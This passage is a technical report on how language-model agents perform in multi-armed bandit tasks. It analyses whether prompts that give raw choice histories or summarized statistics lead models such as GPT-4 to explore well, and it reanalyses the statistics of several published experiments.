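# Raw interaction history versus summarized statistics in the prompts of language-model decision agents

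## The choice task and two ways of showing the past

A large language model is a program that takes a text and produces a continuation of it. Developers also use these models as decision agents. The model reads a description of a situation and names an action, another program carries out the action, and the result goes into the text for the next choice. In the simplest setup, the model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, do not change between choices. The model's only information about its own past is then in the prompt, the text it receives each time, so the developer has to decide how to present that past.

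Prompts commonly show the past in one of two forms. A raw history lists every past choice and its reward in order. A summarized history gives the number of times the agent chose each option and that option's average reward, both computed outside the model. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested many prompts on three models, and the only configuration that explored reliably had a summarized history in its prompt.

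### The bandit task

Their test was the multi-armed bandit, a task of repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently, so the options are called arms. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic protocol, which has $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. In each round the agent picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. In the Bernoulli version, every reward is either 1 (a win) or 0 (a loss), and arm $a$ wins with a fixed, unknown probability $\mu_a$. A website choosing which headline to show faces roughly this problem, with clicks as wins. So does a doctor choosing among treatments for one patient after another, which was the original application.

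The agent sees only the reward of the arm it chooses, so it cannot find out that an arm is good without trying it. If the arm turns out to be bad, the agent earns less reward than it could have from a better one. This is the tradeoff between exploration (choosing in order to learn) and exploitation (choosing what looks best now). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the bandit as the simplest setting that isolates this tradeoff.

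Take three buttons, blue, green and red, and an agent that has pressed them twelve times. The raw history might read:

```
blue, reward 1
green, reward 0
red, reward 1
blue, reward 1
green, reward 1
blue, reward 0
red, reward 0
blue, reward 1
green, reward 1
blue, reward 0
green, reward 0
blue, reward 1
```

The summarized history of the same twelve rounds is much shorter:

| Button | Plays | Average reward |
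| --- | --- | --- |
| blue | 6 | 0.67 |
| green | 4 | 0.50 |
| red | 2 | 0.50 |

After a hundred rounds the list would have a hundred lines and the table would still have three.

The usual measure of how well an agent does is regret, the expected reward it loses by not always playing the best arm. If $\mu^*$ is the win probability of the best arm and $a_t$ is the arm chosen in round $t$, then

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}.$$

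Regret is calculated from the true win probabilities, so a lucky streak on a bad arm does not lower it. Only the experimenter, who knows these probabilities, can compute it. If blue wins with probability 0.6, green with 0.5 and red with 0.8, each press of blue loses 0.2 expected wins compared with red, and each press of green loses 0.3. The twelve rounds above therefore have a regret of 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.4. A good agent's regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. It stays at 0.2 for an agent that settles permanently on blue, and averages about 0.17 for one that keeps pressing all three buttons equally often.

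### Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared their models with three standard rules, which are the reference points for the rest of this report. In the notation used here, $n_a$ is the number of plays of arm $a$, $w_a$ is its number of wins, and $\bar\mu_a = w_a/n_a$ is its average.

**Greedy** picks the arm with the highest $\bar\mu_a$. In the example it picks blue, at 0.67. Under the true probabilities supposed above, blue is the worse arm, and Greedy may never leave it. Greedy leaves blue only if blue's average falls to 0.5, which happens when its losses catch up with its wins. Blue has two more wins than losses and wins 60 percent of the time, so the chance that this ever happens is $(0.4/0.6)^2 = 4/9$. With probability 5/9, Greedy never presses red again, in which case its regret by round 100 is 20.

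Greedy can fail in the same way with other numbers. If it starts by playing each arm once, and the best arm loses while another arm wins, the best arm's average is 0 and the other arm's average can never fall back to 0, so Greedy never returns to the best arm. More starting plays make this kind of failure rarer, but slowly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a result that, with $n$ starting plays per arm, the probability of failure falls no faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) reports that Greedy does better with very many arms, because it then explores a good deal without being designed to, whereas it explores little with three or five arms.

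The crudest fix, known as ε-Greedy, is to press a random button in some fraction of the rounds and act greedily in the rest. It eventually finds the best arm, but some of its random presses keep landing on arms that the history has already ruled out. Its regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, while the regret of the two rules below grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$.

**UCB**, for Upper Confidence Bound, gives each arm a bonus for being little tried, and picks the arm with the highest total:

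$$\bar\mu_a + \sqrt{C/n_a}.$$

With $C = 1$, the setting that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, the totals are 1.07 for blue, 1.00 for green and 1.21 for red. UCB picks red, which has been played only twice.

The bonus can be read as a bound on the likely error in an arm's average. In the version that Slivkins analyses, $C = 2\log T$, and an average over $n$ independent plays differs from the true value by more than the radius $r_a = \sqrt{C/n}$ with probability at most $2/T^4$. Suppose that every arm's average is within its radius of the true value. Then the best arm's total is at least $\mu^*$. If UCB picks arm $a$, that arm's total is also at least $\mu^*$, and it is at most $\mu_a + 2r_a$, so $\mu^* - \mu_a \le 2r_a$. UCB can therefore pick an arm that is worse by $\Delta$ only while the radius is at least $\Delta/2$, which lasts for about $8\log T/\Delta^2$ plays of that arm. Setting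 $C = 1$ loses this guarantee but gives a smaller bonus that tends to work well in practice. The choice of $C$ can change how the arms rank. For $T = 100$ the theoretical value is about 9.2, and at that value even green (2.02) would rank above blue (1.91).

**Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution over each arm's win probability, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. For Bernoulli rewards the bookkeeping is easy. Before any data every win probability between 0 and 1 counts as equally plausible, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). A win adds 1 to the first parameter and a loss adds 1 to the second, as *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) lays out. The updated distribution, or posterior, is

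$$\text{Beta}(1 + w_a,\; 1 + n_a - w_a),$$

which comes to Beta(5, 3) for blue, Beta(3, 3) for green and Beta(2, 2) for red. (Slivkins prints the second parameter as one plus the number of plays. That is a slip; it should be one plus the losses.) Blue has the highest mean, 0.625, but red's distribution is the widest, and a fair share of its draws come out on top. Working out the integrals, Thompson sampling picks blue 51 percent of the time, green 22 percent and red 27 percent. These are also the probabilities that each arm is the best one, given the history and the uniform starting point.

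| | blue | green | red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average (Greedy) | **0.67** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bonus with C = 1 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Total, before rounding (UCB) | 1.07 | 1.00 | **1.21** |
| Posterior | Beta(5, 3) | Beta(3, 3) | Beta(2, 2) |
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks it | 51% | 22% | 27% |

Thompson sampling becomes more selective with more data. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one arm has won 600 of 1,000 plays, a second 400 of 1,000, and a third 2 of 5. A greedy rule would keep playing the first arm almost indefinitely. Thompson sampling picks the first with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18, and the second almost never. The second and third have the same observed average, but after only five plays the third could still be better than the first, whereas the second almost certainly isn't.

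### Estimating and deciding

Russo and colleagues describe Greedy as fitting a model to past data and then choosing the action that is best according to the model. Any bandit agent can be divided into these two steps, provided that the first includes uncertainty. The estimation step turns the history into an estimate of each arm's payoff and some measure of how far off that estimate might be. The decision step uses those estimates to make a choice. Greedy and UCB can share an estimation step. In the example, they start from the same averages and counts but choose differently because Greedy ignores the counts in its decision step.

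The kinds of prompt differ in how much of this work they leave to the model. With a raw history, the model has to do both the estimation step and the decision step. A summarized history does most of the estimation by giving the averages and counts, though the model still has to work out that an average over two plays is less reliable than an average over six. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) goes further with a prompt called algorithm-guided support, which gives each arm's estimated value and exploration bonus. This completes the estimation step and leaves only the decision. To follow UCB, the model just has to add the two numbers for each arm and compare the sums.

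| Prompt | What it contains about red after 12 rounds | What the model still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw history | two of the twelve lines, "red, reward 1" and "red, reward 0" | estimation and decision |
| Summarized history | 2 plays, average 0.50 | judge the uncertainty, then decide |
| Algorithm-guided support (bonus with C = 1) | value 0.50, bonus 0.71 | decide |

An observer can rarely tell from a single choice which step went wrong. If a model reads the raw list and presses blue, it may have tallied everything correctly and then chosen greedily, miscounted red's record, or never counted at all. Thompson sampling, which counts correctly and doesn't choose greedily, would also press blue about half the time. One way to separate these possibilities is to keep the task fixed but replace the raw list with summarized statistics, so that the model no longer has to count.

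### Why the table adds no information

That comparison is only clean if the two prompts contain the same information about the arms. In the Bernoulli bandit they do. Let $\pi_t(a_t)$ be the probability with which the agent chose arm $a_t$ in round $t$, given what it had seen by then. The probability of the whole history, for given win probabilities $\mu$, is a product over rounds:

$$P(\text{history} \mid \mu) = \prod_{t} \pi_t(a_t)\, \mu_{a_t}^{r_t} (1-\mu_{a_t})^{1-r_t},$$

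where $r_t$ is the reward. Collecting the factors that belong to the same arm gives

$$P(\text{history} \mid \mu) = \Big[\prod_t \pi_t(a_t)\Big] \prod_a \mu_a^{w_a} (1-\mu_a)^{n_a - w_a}.$$

The bracket describes how the agent made its choices. It does not contain $\mu$, because the agent never saw $\mu$, so it cancels when we compare two guesses about the arms. The rest depends only on each arm's numbers of wins and plays. In the example, it is $\mu_b^4(1-\mu_b)^2 \cdot \mu_g^2(1-\mu_g)^2 \cdot \mu_r(1-\mu_r)$, regardless of the order of the rounds.

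Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. Plays and averages qualify because multiplying them gives the number of wins. If the average is rounded to two decimals, the wins can still be recovered as long as the button has fewer than a hundred plays. The table above could come from 2,494,800 different raw lists, all of which support the same conclusions about the three buttons. Slivkins proves that the posterior stays the same if the rounds are shuffled, or if the algorithm that collected the data is replaced with another that could have produced the same history.

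The proof requires the complete history. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that starts with one arm and plays it again in the second round only if it won. Someone who knows the algorithm and sees only the second round can infer from a repeat of that arm that it won in the first. So when a prompt keeps only the most recent rounds, the pattern of choices may contain evidence that a tally of those rounds would omit.

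Nie and colleagues define sufficiency by performance instead. A way of writing the history is sufficient if the best possible agent reading it has the same long-run average regret as the best possible agent reading the raw list. This requirement is weaker, since even a table that left out the first fifty rounds would meet it, because fifty rounds stop mattering when $T$ is large enough. Both definitions agree about the table of plays and averages, but neither covers how a particular language model will use it.

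The raw list contains everything in the table, so the table is redundant for an agent that can count. If a model behaves differently when it gets the table, the cause must be how it processes the two texts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to summarize the list reliably, perhaps because of arithmetic errors, or may not fully recognize that it should. The model may also react to the order of the rounds, which the table omits. For instance, it may respond to a recent run of losses, which in this task is noise.

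This assumes that rewards are independent and that each arm's win probability stays fixed. Slivkins lists several models in which the probability changes, whether by shifting a little from round toround, jumping a few times, or following a random walk. If blue's win probability in round $t$ is $\mu_{b,t}$, each reward is evidence about its own round, and the factors no longer reduce to a count. Suppose that blue's six results had come in the order 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The table would still show blue at 0.67 over 6 plays. That is the right summary if payoffs are fixed. If they drift, the two latest losses deserve more weight than the early wins, and only the raw list shows that they came last. In a drifting task, a model may therefore read the table correctly and still do worse than it would with the raw list.

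With fixed payoffs, though, why would a model explore well from a table but badly from the list, when it could have computed the table itself? The answer depends on which of the two steps fails, and on whether that step still fails in newer models and in tasks that have no short table. It also bears on whether a model that succeeds with the table is following a rule or pursuing high reward as its own objective.

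## The 2024 experiment that exchanged the raw list for a table

Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the list with the table in prompts to three models from 2023, without giving them extra training: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 compressed to four bits per weight. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the numbers below are dated, although later work still refers to them.

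### Two bandits and 32 prompts

Each bandit in the experiment has one good arm, and the other arms are all equally bad. The hard instance has five arms. The good one wins with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The easy instance has four arms, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.5. A gap of 0.2 is small for a game of a hundred rounds. If an agent tried each of the five arms twenty times, the difference between two arms' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 (own calculation), so a bad arm would quite often look better than the good one.

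The prompt describes the task and gives the number of rounds and the history so far. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied it in five ways with two options each, making $2^5 = 32$ prompts.

| | Basic option | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story | press colored buttons | choose advertisements for visitors to a website |
| Framing | neutral | hint to explore |
| History | raw list | table of plays and averages |
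| Answer | one arm | a probability for each arm, from which a program draws |
| Reasoning | answer only | chain of thought before the answer |

There was a reason to expect each change to help. Websites often use bandit algorithms to choose what to show, so the advertising story might prompt a model to use what it has learned about such algorithms. The hint might do the same. A model might also be able to produce good probabilities but be bad at drawing from them, in which case it would do better to write them down and let a program draw.

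They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At temperature 0 the output is deterministic, so any exploration comes from the model's own choices and not from random sampling. GPT-4 did not reliably write out any reasoning when the request to think step by step appeared only in the opening instructions, so they added a variant that repeated the request at the end of the message containing the history. They call this variant reinforced chain of thought, but I will call it the reminder.

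The authors describe the hint as explicitly suggesting a balance between exploration and exploitation, and in the advertising story it does so at some length. In the successful buttons prompt that they print, however, the hint is just the phrase "You are a bandit algorithm". The table in that prompt has a line for every button, including those with no presses. After two rounds, the raw list has two lines and omits the untried buttons, while the table has five lines, at least three of which give a count of 0. So the table saves the model some counting and also shows it which buttons it hasn't tried.

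These experiments are expensive because every round of every run requires a separate query to the model. The budget allowed all 48 combinations of prompt and temperature on GPT-3.5, with 20 runs of 100 rounds each. Llama 2 was tested with 32 combinations and ten runs each, on the hard instance only. GPT-4 cost at least ten times as much as GPT-3.5, so the main experiment used only ten of its 72 possible configurations, with ten runs of 100 rounds each. A few longer experiments ran for 200 and 500 rounds. Including side experiments with only three runs, the study tried 21 of the 72 configurations. The finding that only one configuration succeeded applies to those 21 and to the many tested on the two weaker models.

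### Why the authors did not rely on reward

Ten runs per prompt are too few to tell a good explorer from a bad one by comparing rewards. In a hundred rounds of the hard instance, an agent that always plays the good arm wins 60 times on average, and one that never plays it wins 40 times. Luck alone gives each run a standard deviation of about 5 wins. UCB and Greedy, run a thousand times each, have median rewards only 3 wins apart.

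The median rewards of Greedy and Thompson sampling barely differ, even after the number of rounds doubles to 200. The paper reports reward on a scale where 0 corresponds to always playing a bad arm and 1 to always playing the good one. After 200 rounds, Greedy's median is 0.60 and Thompson sampling's is 0.59, although Greedy abandons the best arm in 47 percent of its runs and Thompson sampling almost never does. The median doesn't depend on how badly the worse half of the runs went, and nearly all of Greedy's bad runs fall in that half.

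The experiment therefore measured two kinds of behavior that should lead to large losses later. A run has a suffix failure at round $t$ if the agent never chooses the best arm from round $t$ to the end. The paper reports the share of runs with a suffix failure at $t = T/2$, meaning that the agent never chooses the best arm in the second half. Such an agent gets no new evidence about that arm, so more rounds may not help.

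The opposite problem is an agent that never narrows down its choices. To detect it, they take the least-played arm's share of the plays in each run, average over runs, and multiply by the number of arms:

$$K \cdot \text{MinFrac} = K \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{\text{runs}} \left( \min_a \frac{n_a}{T} \right).$$

This measure equals 1 if the agent plays all arms equally often. With five arms and 100 rounds, a value of 0.05 means that the least-played arm got one play on average. If the value stays well above those of UCB and Thompson sampling and doesn't fall over time, they count this as a uniform-like failure. They also report GreedyFrac, the share of rounds in which the agent picks an arm with the best average so far.

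Longer runs suggest that both measures predict losses. GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds each with the basic prompt. In more than 60 percent of them it chose the best arm only a handful of times, and by the end its average reward was far below that of UCB and Thompson sampling. With two prompts that asked for probabilities, one with the raw list and one with the table, GPT-4 had no suffix failures over 200 rounds, but it kept spreading its choices and also earned clearly less than the standard algorithms.

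Other researchers have since adopted these measures. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses both and warns that 20 runs are too few for sweeping claims about which method is better. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on bandit tasks had lower regret but more suffix failures than the same model before training, so the measures can't simply stand in for reward. A model can earn more reward over a few hundred rounds and still be more likely to get stuck, which matters for the central comparison below.

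### GPT-4 over a hundred rounds

These are the results for GPT-4 on the hard instance with the buttons story. Except where noted in a row, the temperature is 0 and the model names a single button.

| Prompt or algorithm | Suffix failures | K · MinFrac | GreedyFrac | Median reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw list (basic prompt) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Raw list, temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
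| Raw list, answer as probabilities | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Raw list, chain of thought | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Raw list, hint | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Table | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Table, hint, chain of thought | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Same, temperature 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Same, answer as probabilities | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| **Table, hint, chain of thought with reminder** | **0.00** | **0.33** | **0.69** | **0.47** |
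| Greedy | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| UCB | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

No single change to the basic prompt fixes the problem, and the table alone doesn't help. GPT-4 has suffix failures in six of ten runs with the table and five of ten with the raw list, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few runs.

The table does change how GPT-4 fails. GreedyFrac rises from 0.52 to 0.99, and because it is averaged over about a thousand choices per prompt, this result is much more reliable than the failure counts. With the table and no reasoning, GPT-4 behaves almost exactly like Greedy and makes no visible use of the table's counts.

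With the raw list, the model often departs from the greedy choice but doesn't collect much information by doing so. Nearly half of its choices go to a button that does not have the best average. Yet its least-played button gets less than one press per run on average, so in at least three of the ten runs there was some button that it never pressed (own calculation from the rounded figure). The paper's traces of individual runs also show it staying with one button for long stretches.

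Adding the hint and an ordinary request for chain of thought to the table reduces suffix failures to three runs in ten, but GPT-4 is still very greedy, with a GreedyFrac of 0.93. With the reminder, there are no suffix failures and GreedyFrac drops to 0.69, between Thompson sampling and UCB. Repeating one sentence probably matters this much because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning without the reminder, so many of the "chain of thought" runs may have contained little of it. The difference between three failures and none in ten runs each could easily be luck (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.21, own calculation), though the change in GreedyFrac probably isn't.

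On this evidence, GPT-4 needed to reason about the table before the counts led it to explore. But none of the ten configurations has the table and the reminder without the hint, and none has the raw list with both the hint and the reminder. The successful prompt differs from every raw-list prompt tested in at least three ways.

The successful prompt was also not tested on the easy instance or with the advertising story. Other GPT-4 prompts did well on the easy instance, where none of the nine tried with buttons had a suffix failure. As the paper notes, this is weak evidence of exploration, because most of those prompts behaved almost greedily and Greedy does well there too. Each prompt had only three runs. Greedy fails in 19 percent of runs on this instance, so it would get through three runs without a failure about half the time. The paper uses Greedy's success on easy instances to explain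 why a concurrent study, which used two arms with a gap of 0.6, had found GPT-4 good at bandits.

### The same exchange on the weaker models

The 2024 experiment tested every raw-list prompt with the table as well for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but not for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 does worse with the table. On the hard instance with buttons, eight pairs of configurations ask for a single button and differ only in the history format. In all eight, the table version is greedier and has more suffix failures. The totals are 60 failures in 160 runs with the raw list and 104 in 160 with the table (own tally). In the four pairs that ask for probabilities instead, the table does better in some and worse in others.

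Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't make the table work for GPT-3.5 either. With the hint and chain of thought, at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 picks the best-looking button 44 percent of the time from the raw list and 100 percent of the time from the table, and suffix failures rise from 0.65 to 0.85. The table version is the prompt that worked on GPT-4, minus a reminder to write out the reasoning, which GPT-3.5 didn't need. GPT-3.5 almost never presses its least-played button, so it did not try every button even once, although the table listed untried buttons with a count of 0.

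The raw list isn't a success for GPT-3.5, however. Two of the raw-list configurations have no suffix failures at all, but only because the model spreads its presses widely, and their median rewards are among the ordinary poor ones. Llama 2 shows yet another pattern. Without chain of thought, the table lowers its suffix failures from 0.90 or more to 0.50, which is about Greedy's rate. With chain of thought at temperature 0, the table raises them from 0.80 to 1.00. (The paper prints the same numbers for Llama 2 under both stories, apparently by mistake, so only the buttons results are usable.)

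The table made GPT-3.5 fail more often. If counting had been the only obstacle, the table should have helped all three models, or at least not hurt them. Giving a model correct averages can make it rely on them, and choosing by averages alone is the Greedy strategy.

### Forty runs with each format

Krishnamurthy and colleagues reran the successful prompt on the hard instance, in 40 runs of 200 rounds each. They also tested a version that the first hundred-round experiment did not include, with the same hint, chain of thought and reminder, but with the raw list instead of the table. Because these were new runs, the successful prompt's results can't be due only to picking the luckiest of ten.

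| | Raw list | Table | Greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suffix failures | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| K · MinFrac | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| GreedyFrac | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Median reward | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Runs | 40 | 40 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

The authors conclude that the version with the table succeeds and the version with the raw list fails, but the difference is less clear-cut. The failure rates correspond to five runs in 40 with the raw list and one in 40 with the table. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.20, own calculation). The paper reports no such test. If the true rates were 12.5 and 2.5 percent, it would take about 125 runs of each prompt to have an 80 percent chance of confirming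 the difference at the usual 5 percent level. Those runs would require 50,000 queries in total, about as many as the authors sent to GPT-4 in the whole study.

The experiment gives good evidence that the raw-list version gets stuck more often than UCB. If its true failure rate were UCB's 2 percent, five or more failures would occur in only about one of every 800 sets of 40 runs. The table's single failure is consistent with a rate like UCB's, but also with any rate up to about 13 percent, including the rate observed with the raw list. These two comparisons with UCB therefore don't show that the two formats differ from each other.

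The raw-list version also earned a higher median reward, 0.65 against 0.54, a difference of about 4.4 wins over the 200 rounds. The table version's median was even lower than Greedy's, but Greedy's figures show that median reward at this run length is a weak indicator of how well an agent explores.

The paper argues that the losses from stuck runs add up over time, because each stuck run loses 0.2 expected wins in every further round. Four extra stuck runs in 40 lower the average by 0.02 wins per run per round. If the two prompts otherwise performed equally after round 200, the raw list's lead of 4.4 wins would be gone after about 220 more rounds. This assumes that stuck runs stay stuck and that the table version stops losing more wins to exploration than the raw-list version does. The second assumption is uncertain. With the table, the least-played button gets about 12 presses in 200 rounds,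 compared with about 4 with the raw list and 9 under Thompson sampling. In the earlier hundred-round runs, the figure for the table was about 7, so the rate of exploration had not fallen by much. Nobody ran either prompt for longer, so it is unknown whether the table version would overtake the raw-list version.

The curves for individual runs support the paper's interpretation. Each curve shows the share of rounds so far in which the model chose the best button. With the table, nearly all the curves climb slowly towards 1, much like those of Thompson sampling. With the raw list, most look like UCB's, but several fall towards 0. These are the runs that got stuck, and they would be hard to explain as ordinary slow learning. The traces of individual choices also show the model switching buttons often with the table and staying on one button for long stretches with the raw list.

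I think the table did change GPT-4's behavior. With the table, the least-played button gets more than twice as many presses, and the curves have a different shape. But 40 runs are too few to establish that the table reduced the rate of suffix failures, which is the claim the paper's conclusion depends on. The raw-list version also shouldn't be grouped with the basic prompt. It avoided a suffix failure in 35 of its 40 runs, and apart from the failures its statistics are close to UCB's.

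Replacing the list with the table moved GPT-4 towards Greedy in one prompt and slightly away from it in another. Its greediness rose from 0.52 to 0.99 without the hint or reasoning, but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 with both of them and the reminder.

### Single decisions on borrowed histories

In a full run, the model's early choices determine what it sees later, so small differences can grow. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran a test without this feedback. They generated 50 histories of 30 rounds each, gave them to GPT-3.5, and recorded only its next choice. The histories came from random button presses, UCB, or Thompson sampling. They counted how often the model chose a button with the best average and how often it chose one of the least-pressed.

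| | Best average: random / UCB / Thompson histories | Least pressed: random / UCB / Thompson histories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw list | 0.34 / 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.24 |
| Raw list, chain of thought | 0.50 / 0.84 / 0.58 | 0.12 / 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Raw list, hint | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.60 / 0.38 / 0.38 |
| Table | 0.82 / 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.28 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| UCB | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.09 / 0.26 |
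| Thompson sampling | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.30 / 0.12 / 0.12 |

The authors hoped to find out whether the failing prompts were too greedy or too uniform. They judge that the table without reasoning is too greedy and the raw list with the hint is too uniform, but they could not classify the other two, which they consider within the range of the standard algorithms. That is generous to the plain raw list, whose rates of choosing the button with the best average, 0.34 and 0.36, are below every rate for UCB and Thompson sampling. But they are right that a single choice is hard to judge without knowing where the history came from, since UCB picks a least-pressed button 46 percent of the time on random histories and 9 percent of the time on histories it produced itself.

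Comparing the first and fourth rows shows the effect of format. In both, the model reads the same kind of history, which it didn't produce itself, and the prompt neither gives a hint nor asks for reasoning. Replacing the list with the table raises the share of greedy choices by 34 to 58 percentage points, depending on the source of the history. The table makes GPT-3.5 greedier at the moment of choice, and the effect doesn't depend on a run that had already gone wrong. The test can't show whether GPT-3.5 was exploring or miscounting when it read the raw list.

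### Two ways to read the result

The paper offers a favorable interpretation and an unfavorable one. In the favorable one, GPT-4 can explore if given the right prompt. One suffix failure in 40 fresh runs supports this for the hard instance and this particular wording. The sensitivity to wording is a reason for caution. All three models reacted to small changes in the prompt, and the changes interacted, so the experiment could not show which ones helped. A developer who takes the favorable view would still have to find a working prompt for each new model and task by trial and error.

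In the unfavorable interpretation, GPT-4 succeeded because someone else had summarized the history, so it should fail where summarizing is hard. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call outside summarizing "important" for good behavior in the preprint's abstract and "essential" in the conference version. The results don't support "essential", at least for this bandit, because GPT-4 mostly succeeded with the raw list, failing five times compared with once with the table.

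*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models in tasks where an adversary may choose the losses, gives some independent support for the weaker claim. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that a later version of the paper includes their hard instance over 100 rounds, and that both GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o did well on it with a prompt that asked for reasoning and for probabilities. This prompt listed losses reweighted by how likely the agent had been to choose each arm, rather than a table of averages. The reweighting was also calculated outside the model. Without it, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. So processing the history in a different way also helped.

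But in one task from the same work, summarizing did harm. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 a choice between two actions and showed it the losses of both after every round. At first, the action with the higher loss alternated from round to round. After some point, it was always the first action. With the full list of losses, GPT-4 did better than the best single action chosen in hindsight, which is possible because an agent that follows the pattern can switch at the right moments. With only the total loss of each action, it did much worse than two standard algorithms, and the difference between the two formats was far too large to be chance. The totals omitted the order of the rounds, which mattered in this task but is irrelevant in a bandit with fixed payoffs.

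In later comparisons with fixed payoffs, the table still tends to do better. *Semantic Bandits* (2026), for example, found that Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, did better overall with summaries than with full histories, though the games were very short.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues were more worried about tasks in which a table would barely shorten the history. If there are very many arms, or if payoffs depend on a description that changes every round, the agent may try each combination of arm and description only once or twice, and a table of separate averages is then almost as long as the list. Even in the simple case where payoffs depend linearly on the description, someone would have to run a regression outside the model and put its results in the prompt. They would also have to decide which features to include and how to express the uncertainty, so a good part of the agent's learning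 would happen outside the language model.

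## Prompts that do more of the calculation

Algorithm-guided support goes a step further than the table of plays and averages by adding each arm's exploration bonus, which Nie and colleagues compute as

$$\alpha\sqrt{\ln t / n_a},$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 1$, the twelve-round example looks like this:

| Button | Plays | Value | Bonus | Total |
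| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blue | 6 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.31 |
| green | 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.29 |
| red | 2 | 0.50 | 1.11 | **1.61** |

UCB picks red, as it did with the simpler bonus. The logarithm makes a button's bonus grow slowly while the agent ignores it, so UCB eventually returns to every button. Red's bonus, for example, would reach 1.52 if the agent ignored it until round 100. A model given the value and bonus for each button can choose between them without information about how the bonus works.

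Nie and colleagues state their definition of sufficiency, which compares the best possible readers of two formats, as a formula. They call a way of writing the history, $\phi$, a "sufficient textualization" if

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\left[\inf_{\pi\in\Pi^{\phi}}\frac{R(\pi)}{T}-\inf_{\pi\in\Pi^{\text{raw}}}\frac{R(\pi)}{T}\right]=0.$$

Here $\Pi^{\phi}$ contains the agents that read the rewritten history, $\Pi^{\text{raw}}$ contains those that read the raw list, and $R(\pi)$ is an agent's regret after $T$ rounds. Algorithm-guided support passes because UCB needs only the two numbers and its regret per round shrinks to zero. The formula makes sense only if $R$ is an average or a worst case over many tasks. On a single fixed task, an agent that happens to press the best button every time has zero regret no matter what it reads, so even a blank prompt would pass.

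### Sixteen games and four models

To see how actual models read the three formats, Nie and colleagues built a benchmark called BanditBench, and they published the final version of the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Its simple bandits come in 16 versions. Each has 5 or 20 arms, pays either win-or-lose rewards or rewards from a normal distribution, and has an easy and a hard variant. The arms are videos with meaningless names such as "AA" or clothes with names such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". Games with the larger number of arms last 1,000 rounds and the others 200. (The passage on game length gives 30 and 10 arms, but those are the sizes of the benchmark's movie task. The configuration table and the results have 20 and 5.)

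Four Google models from 2024 played each game 30 times with each format: Gemini 1.5 Pro, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two small open models, Gemma-9B and Gemma-2B.

The prompts printed in the paper differ from the one that worked for GPT-4. All of them include the hint that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation. None instructs the model to reason, and the raw-list prompts forbid any explanation. According to the paper, the support comes with descriptions of bandit algorithms, but the printed examples contain none and never tell the model to add the two numbers.

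The examples also give an untried item the same bonus as an item chosen once. After four rounds with five items, the untried item has an average of 0 and a bonus of 1.00. UCB would try it next, but an agent that added the printed numbers would choose the one item that had won, which has a total of 2.00 against 1.00 for each of the others. If the experiments used the same convention, an agent that added correctly did not quite follow UCB.

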